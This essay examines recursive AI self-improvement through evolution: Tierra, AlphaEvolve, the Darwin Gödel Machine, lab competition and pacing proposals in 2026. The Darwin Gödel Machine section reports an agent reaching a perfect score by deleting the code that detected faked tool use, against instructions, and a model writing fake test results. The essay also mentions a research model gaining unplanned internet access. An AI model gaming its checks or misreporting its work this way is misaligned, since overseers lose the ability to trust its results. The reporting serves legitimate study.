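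### Would an AI keep the goals its developers gave it?

If AI did make such a leap, its developers would also want its goals to survive it. Natural selection favoured people whose appetites for things like food and sex led them to leave descendants, but modern people use contraception to have sex without conceiving.

Byrnes imagines a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa and came back today. The designer gave people a liking for sweet food, and they invented ice cream. The designer also gave them a love of high viewpoints so that they would survey the land, and they now admire the view in video games. These drives still work as intended, but people have changed their surroundings so much that the results would astonish the designer. An AI that kept inventing things could also change its surroundings so much that its behavior would astonish its developers.

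Optimists point out that humans have not died out and that most people still want children. They also note that Byrnes's designer left for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can firmly oppose making one, so an AI could learn that preference before it acquires the skill.

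Pope adds that modern people grew up in the modern world and learned from it, so they are more like newly trained systems than old ones behaving unexpectedly in a new setting. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this is hardly comforting, since developers will also keep training new systems on new data and in new conditions.

Pope's other evidence comes from AI itself. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the techniques to clash badly with any of the advances. This is only a prediction, and Pope urges researchers to test it. All eleven advances were small compared with the leap that Soares has in mind, so even a good result would leave much of the worry unresolved.

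### A mind or a civilisation?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that a single program could set off a leap. His 2021 essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* disputes the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely, according to Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay written in response, quotes Chiang's view that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation, not in individuals.

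The human case supports Chiang here. People got from stone tools to rockets by making tools and ideas that helped others make better ones, not by thinking hard about their own brains. This took a very large number of people, most of whom never met.

Since 2021, however, AI has started writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Chiang can still say that a civilisation is doing the improving, because those laboratories depend on human researchers, chip factories and power stations. But this is less reassuring now that AI systems do some of the civilisation's work. Many copies of one model can also work in parallel and share results, so a single company might run something like a research community made up mostly of AIs.

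How much faster that community could go depends on the work that people still have to do. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the research and does it s times as fast, while the rest continues at human speed and neither part can start until the other is finished. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, doing half of the research makes the whole process only about twice as fast. Doing 90% makes it about 9 times as fast, and doing 99% makes it about 50 times as fast. AI's share of the work could therefore grow steadily for years with modest effects, and progress could then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last human tasks. Experiments that can't be sped up would slow this acceleration, even if AI ran them.

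## Tierra, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: evolution run in software

Some programmers deliberately run an evolutionary process, which nobody who made a hand-axe or a steam engine was trying to do. Their software makes many versions of a program, copies some more than others, and repeats the cycle many times. This makes the evolutionary argument easier to test, because the programmers can record every version and rerun the process with one part removed.

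Tierra, from around 1990, used random mutation and had no goal. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025, a language model writes the changes and people choose the test that scores them.

### Tierra: evolution without a goal

In most simulated evolution, a programmer decides in advance which variants count as good. Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection. He therefore built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time.

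Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions. Each run began with one program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much free memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then started running too. Once the programs had filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting them to make room. It generally deleted the oldest first, but programs that made many errors went sooner.

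Tierra flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and less often elsewhere in memory. Almost any such change would break a program in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate these changes. It has only 32 instructions, and a program jumps to the nearest matching pattern rather than to an exact address. The variation was blind, but a person had designed the programs' environment to make it more productive.

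Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of running time. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying code, halfway through the program, into the marker for the program's end. The mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run code in their neighbours' memory, so they used a neighbour's copying code. When hosts became scarce, the parasites died off, and then the hosts recovered.

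More complicated relationships followed:

- Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasites. A parasite of 51 instructions then got round the resistance.
- "Hyper-parasites" took over the processor of any parasite that used their copying code and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites to extinction.
- This left populations of close relatives, in which some 61-instruction programs could reproduce only beside others of their kind. Each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it.
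- "Cheaters" of 27 instructions sat between these neighbours and seized control as it passed.

Nobody had programmed any of this. Tierra's programs improved in that they came to need less processor time to reproduce. But the parasites and cheaters gained by dropping code and using other programs' code instead. They resemble the RNA strands in Spiegelman's test tube, which became better only at copying themselves.

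### Why Tierra's programs stopped growing

In the longest runs, Tierra gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, so size alone brought no advantage. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of running time. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million instructions of running time, and Ray never saw programs in these runs grow much longer. In runs that favoured large programs, length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds too, although one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

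Copying errors are one likely reason. If each instruction has a chance u of going wrong, a program of length L produces a perfect copy with probability:

(1 − u)^L

If copying introduces one error per 2,000 instructions, 96% of copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, but only 67% are at 800 instructions and 50% at 1,400. Two populations died out soon after their most common programs grew from the 400 range to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suggests that these programs had become too long to reproduce accurately at that error rate. Some errors are harmless, so the error rate doesn't set a strict limit on length, but longer programs need more accurate copying.

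Selection in Tierra also favoured few abilities beyond self-copying. Memory and processor time were the same everywhere, so a program could gain only by copying itself more efficiently, or by exploiting or resisting its neighbours. Ray hoped that pressure from neighbours would keep increasing diversity and complexity, as it may have done among early animals.

The runs were short, however. The longest covered roughly 9,000 generations and would have taken about two days on a large computer of the time. Tierra therefore doesn't show that evolution without a goal must stall, only that it can run for thousands of generations and produce a rich ecology without producing anything people would want to use.

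### AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes and a test decides

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaEvolve to improve computer code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. A person writes a program that gives any candidate solution a numerical score, and supplies some initial code, which may be very poor.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration.
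3. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the person has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines that should replace them.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the result. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
6. It adds promising programs to the database and starts again.

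Keeping only the highest scorers could leave the database full of near-identical programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve avoids this by balancing scores against diversity. For example, it can evolve several separate populations or keep good programs of different lengths.

The variation here is guided. In one illustration, a model is given a program that classifies images and proposes a larger network, a safeguard against overfitting and a newer training method, with a reason for each. A machine-learning engineer might well suggest the same changes, but random edits to the program's text would almost never produce them.

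AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from a language model to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code, and larger models did not help it. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands to evolve hundreds of lines, and Novikov and colleagues found that it did better as the underlying model improved. The two systems differ in other ways, so the model isn't the only reason for the improvement. Still, good suggestions clearly reduce the number of attempts needed.

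### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The obvious method uses 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and was the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. Its developers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

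AlphaEvolve also made Google's own systems more efficient. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 23%, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

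This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale. Speeding up the calculation by 23% cut training time by just 1%, which implies that the calculation takes up only about 5% of training time. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and the easiest ones presumably come first.

A year later the gains were broader. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. In other work, AlphaEvolve cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%.

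Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says AlphaEvolve's loop "mimics natural selection". The loop is closer to artificial selection, because the user typically writes the scoring program, and the software applies that person's standard thousands of times. When Google sells access to AlphaEvolve, it supplies the models, the database and the prompts, but the customer handles the evaluation, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

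Writing a good test can be the hard part of using AlphaEvolve. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions, and they often discovered what to specify only after seeing some results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. The method can be used only on problems whose scoring can be automated.

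### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tries a change and measures the result instead.

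What evolves is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and rewriting whole files. In each round:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
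3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

A parent's chance of selection depends on its score α, between 0 and 1, and on n, the number of working offspring it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent with no offspring has a weight of 0.5 if it scores 50% and about 0.05 if it scores 20%, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of the weaker agent with none. The rule therefore favours high-scoring agents but shifts selection towards those with few offspring.

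After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agents used sensible engineering ideas that a person could easily have had. They could edit individual lines or passages instead of whole files, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

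The Polyglot result also shows that a selected score tends to be too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores partly rewards luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the whole benchmark.

It is also unclear how general the improvements were. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agent with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only about one percentage point higher than the original when both used Claude models. Much of that agent's improvement may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini.

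### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues reran the process with parts missing. The scores are for the best agent on the tasks used in each run.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

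When the original agent made every change, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at improving agents. The other 11 points may come from that feedback, and progress slowed sooner without it. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap unless the reduced versions varied much more. But 80 rounds are too few to show whether the feedback would keep accelerating progress or fade.

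Removing the archive did far more damage. In that run, each new agent replaced the last as long as it could still edit code, even if its score had fallen. With almost no selection, nearly all the change had to come through the Price equation's transmission term. The language model still analyzed failures and proposed improvements, but the best score barely rose, so its edits evidently did not help on average. Even in the full system, only about half of the new agents could still edit code.

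The archive also let the system recover from setbacks. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two changes produced agents that scored lower than their parents, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. Similarly, toolmakers who copied only the best existing hand-axe might never have got from thick axes to thin ones, because the intermediate axes may have been worse.

### High scores without doing the task

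Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to evolve an agent that would prevent a different problem. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long input, it sometimes wrote out what looked like a successful software test without having run anything.

To detect faked tool use, the researchers had the agent's code record a special marker whenever the agent really used a tool. If the marker also appeared in the model's own text, the model had been imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 by using real tools throughout and never faking their use.

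One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, after its lineage had tried methods such as deleting fake tool results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker therefore had no markers to find, even though the model could still fake its tests.

This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents. They say it happened more often when the code was visible. In their main experiments, the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for failed tasks, but the researchers inspected the agents' changes and found no sign of answers hard-coded to pass those tests.

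The winning trick required no intent to deceive, since a random mutation that deleted the same lines would have earned the same score. But a language model may find such shortcuts sooner than random mutation, because it can infer what code is for. Cornish engineers could cheat similarly by secretly shortening an engine's stroke.

AlphaEvolve's tasks often leave less room for this. A checker can confirm that a method multiplies matrices correctly, and Google's proposed circuit had to pass tests showing that it still did the same job. Nobody has an equally complete test of how good a coding agent is.

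### Successors and a worn-out benchmark

These scores are now out of date. The Darwin Gödel Machine used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues noted that newer models could do well on coding benchmarks with simpler agents around them.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful test, according to the research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws make the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of skill. They affect the comparison with 20% less, because both agents used the same model and faced the same tests, although a better agent might also have been better at drawing on remembered answers.

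Later systems have changed the parts that Zhang and colleagues left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides selection with a measure for an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a poor score can therefore still be a valuable ancestor.
- Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, so it doesn't need a separate evolutionary run beforehand.

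In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents (2026) lets the system edit even the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in more than one field to this approach. These systems come closer to the self-designing AIs in Harris's mathematical model.

### What the test and the language model each contributed

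| | Tierra | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Random errors | Edits by a language model that sees earlier programs and scores | Edits by the agent, following another model's suggestion |
| Copying | Each program copies itself, with errors | Software stores exact copies | Software stores exact copies |
| Selection | Competition for memory and processor time | A scoring program, usually written by the user | A fixed rule using benchmark scores and number of offspring |
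| What spread | Cheap self-copying, often with a neighbour's code | High-scoring programs | High-scoring agents and promising neglected ones |

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both made strong progress on useful tasks, and both had a test set by people and a language model to guide variation. Tierra had neither, so comparing it with the other two can't show which mattered more. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive is more informative, because it kept the language model but lost nearly all selection for higher scores, and it made almost no progress.

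Another system, Avida, combined blind variation with rewards. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that Avida's self-copying programs earned rewards for performing logic tasks and became more complex. Competition between hosts and parasites also repeatedly led to more complex functions. Blind variation can therefore go further than it did in Tierra when the environment rewards additional abilities. But performing logic tasks is very different from improving code that expert engineers have already refined, and guidance probably matters most when useful changes are rare.

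The language models also learned to program from code and explanations that people wrote, so they start each round with some of the engineering knowledge that people built up over decades. AlphaEvolve's suggestions come from these models, so it isn't an example of evolution producing good designs from nothing.

Some researchers would rather remove the test, since a system can exploit any score that people set. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes a simulated world in which computing units mutate at random and survive if they process information efficiently enough to maintain themselves. Zare argues that these units could not game human intentions, because people would not set them a goal, and cites Tierra and Avida as evidence that digital evolution can be creative.

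The proposal is theoretical, and Tierra raises doubts about it because its parasites exploited their neighbours even without a score to exploit. A world without a human goal also doesn't select for usefulness to people. Zare concedes that the survival rule is itself a designed criterion, so the designer would still have to find one that favours the kind of intelligence people want.

Ray knew of this problem in 1991 and quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which set their own criteria "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes". He also kept Tierra's programs inside a simulated computer, partly because self-copying programs that evolved on real machines might become hard-to-eradicate viruses. Tierra was a small, contained version of what researchers now call the ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems spread in an open environment and nobody controls the copying.

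## AI laboratories in 2026: competition as a ratchet

The teams that built AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the test and could end a run whenever they liked. Nobody has that power over the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals train their own models, and each decides only its own next step. If the evolutionary argument is right, capability should keep climbing even though no one decides how far or how fast. That requires a ratchet, in which rivals copy each other's gains, better models replace worse ones and the gains last.

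### How rivals copy one another

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights has an exact copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to these "closed" models. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 this way in the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company also published a technical report and some of its software for running models efficiently. A rival could therefore copy the model exactly or try to reproduce the published methods.

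Developers can also copy a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, they collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to give similar ones. This is like copying a finished hand-axe without seeing how it was made. The copy is likely to be patchy, because it may not pick up abilities that the collected answers didn't require.

Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but far behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. The Decoder suggests distillation could be the reason. But tuning a model for those benchmarks could produce the same pattern, so the uneven scores are weak evidence of distillation.

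In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, judged that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to the model's gains but came nowhere close to explaining all of them. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights, which explains many of its gains. It also fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so an unusual boost from copying is unlikely, although those models may have relied on distillation just as much. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

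### How long a lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days, by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with its own index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives estimates from the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body.

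| Source of estimate | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese | 4 to 7 months |

The institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, and one technology executive told NDTV that it would soon disappear. Raschka's figures show the gap rising and falling, without a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. Both groups of models improved enormously over this period.

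The leaders' true advantage may be larger because, as Raschka points out, a laboratory may reach a score with a private model long before it releases a public one. Companies that read the same research and buy similar chips might also reach similar results independently, so a short lag doesn't prove copying.

As in the axe example, copying alone can only let followers catch up with the leaders, so the industry's ratchet also needs something to keep the leaders improving.

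### Why the leaders keep moving

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most capable models of the day. It inferred that companies would struggle to hold their market with an unchanged model, and so face pressure to keep improving their models or to offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

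Falling prices add to this pressure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

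The price falls fastest just after a score first becomes possible, by about 66% a quarter. At that rate, an ability that first costs a dollar costs about 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. A company that stopped improving its best model would lose most of its pricing power in about the time that open-weight developers take to catch up. Roodman and Bye suggest a similar explanation, that a company can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down.

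Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked prices directly only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part of the trend. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may come from subsidy rather than better technology. Another reader suspected that the price of finished work, including retries and a person to check it, falls much more slowly than the price of an answer. Still, subsidy alone can't explain a fall of several hundredfold.

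Customers seem willing to switch. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said people had been prepared to change platforms when they saw something that worked better, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Companies also give up revenue to stay competitive. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Kantrowitz in the interview *Sundar Pichai* that the company's cloud business was forgoing short-term revenue so that Google could use the computing power to develop its best models.

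This is artificial selection, because customers choose which models to use and companies choose which lines of research to continue. It is less clear what they select for. Benchmark scores shape a model's reputation, much as published duty did for Cornish engines, but a model that scores well can be less useful than its scores suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. In *AI #197*, he also judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways.

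Mowshowitz responded by continuing to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5, an older model from a rival company. Developers can likewise go back to an earlier model if a new one disappoints. Open-weight models are even harder to lose, since nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

The ratchet depends on money, however. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. If funding collapsed, old models would remain, but new ones would come more slowly. Similarly, Cornish engines stopped improving around the time copper mining declined.

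### How much of the variation AI now makes

Whether AI development already counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term for any contribution that AI makes to improving models, and others only for AI that improves models without people. AI does not yet improve models without people, but it has contributed to improving them for years. The computer scientist John Thickstun notes that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

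Anthropic's figures show how quickly the first kind has grown. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks these numbers probably overstate the gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In September it said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

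OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents finished research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied a lot with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

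OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are large sacrifices, so the agents probably help more than a little, although people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

So AI produces much of the variation at the leading laboratories, and nearly all of that variation is guided, unlike the random errors in Tierra. This fits the first half of the evolutionary argument poorly. It is harder to determine whether AI's help has made progress faster.

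### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, lists as a finding that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the details:

- AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code.
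- The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. About 88% still needed a human contribution.
- An internal index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant.
- Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

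The measured rate of progress was therefore about 30% higher after April, but a few months of data could easily be too little to tell a real change of that size from chance. The result is evidence against a dramatic speed-up but is compatible with a moderate one.

We would also expect a roughly moderate speed-up given how much of the work people still do. By the earlier formula for partial automation, if AI did 12% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 14% faster. However, code changes are a rough measure of research time, and AI presumably also speeds up many of the changes that people contribute to.

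In November, however, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the faster pace of Google's models and their recent gains were due to advances in recursive self-improvement, as Mint and Mathur both report. He also said that people would continue to oversee the process.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The October report covers Argon and the months before it, whereas Kavukcuoglu was also talking about later models, including Neon, which came out in November. AI could also be a major factor in each new model without accelerating progress, if the remaining problems were getting harder. And Google had a reason to make each statement, since it has to show in a safety report that the risk is under control and can use an interview to impress customers and investors. The October figures deserve more weight because they are based on a measurement, but they are already a little old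 because the field changes so fast.

According to the iXBT article, Google DeepMind said that people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that skill by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in coding ability could not affect the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by the 24 human experts recruited for the study, so it could get an equally good result with about 43% of the computing power. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

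If the result carries over to real laboratories, it could matter more than the share of code that AI writes, because computing power for experiments is expensive and scarce. But somebody had already chosen the eight tasks. Choosing good experiments for a given problem is easier to test than choosing which problem to work on, and an advantage in choosing experiments may not extend to choosing problems. The result still suggests that AI may soon take over at least one of the jobs Google DeepMind assigned to people.

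Some people in the industry expect the remaining jobs to follow soon. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the research firm Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to twelve months, possibly sooner if governments did not slow it down.

### Pauses, withheld models and a government order

Companies and governments did intervene several times in 2026. The US government was the first, and OpenAI then held itself back three times:

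- On 12 June the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).
- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).
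- From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now runs this training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.
- In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

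These cases disprove the strongest version of the claim that nobody is in charge. People noticed problems, stopped the work and accepted some commercial cost. Nothing similar happened in Tierra, where none of the programs could decide to stop.

The interruptions were short, however. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's longest pause lasted about two weeks. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon in October, when GPT-6.1 Astra had been due, and Kantrowitz reports that it beat the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, mathematics, science and office work. The best publicly available model therefore kept improving while one of the leading companies held a model back.

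A company can also use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would slow copying, because outsiders need a model's outputs to distill it, but it might do little to slow the company that keeps the model. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

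### Proposals for a common limit

Some people at the competing laboratories have asked for a way to slow down together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement by about 1,337 employees of the main Western laboratories, including some chief scientists and co-founders, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out what he thinks legislation on pacing should contain and described some steps the company has already taken on its own.

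On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

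A limit of this kind needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to 1/5 lowers the perplexity to 5, and lower is better. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published how its own models had improved on this measure and asked other companies to do the same.

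Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more capable.

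This objection is serious because a limit on one measure favors any improvement that the measure doesn't detect, and competing companies would have a strong reason to look for such improvements. Using several measures would make these harder to find, especially if companies did not know all the tests in advance, but the companies would then have to trust whoever ran the tests.

### A race that nobody controls, or an industry that can stop?

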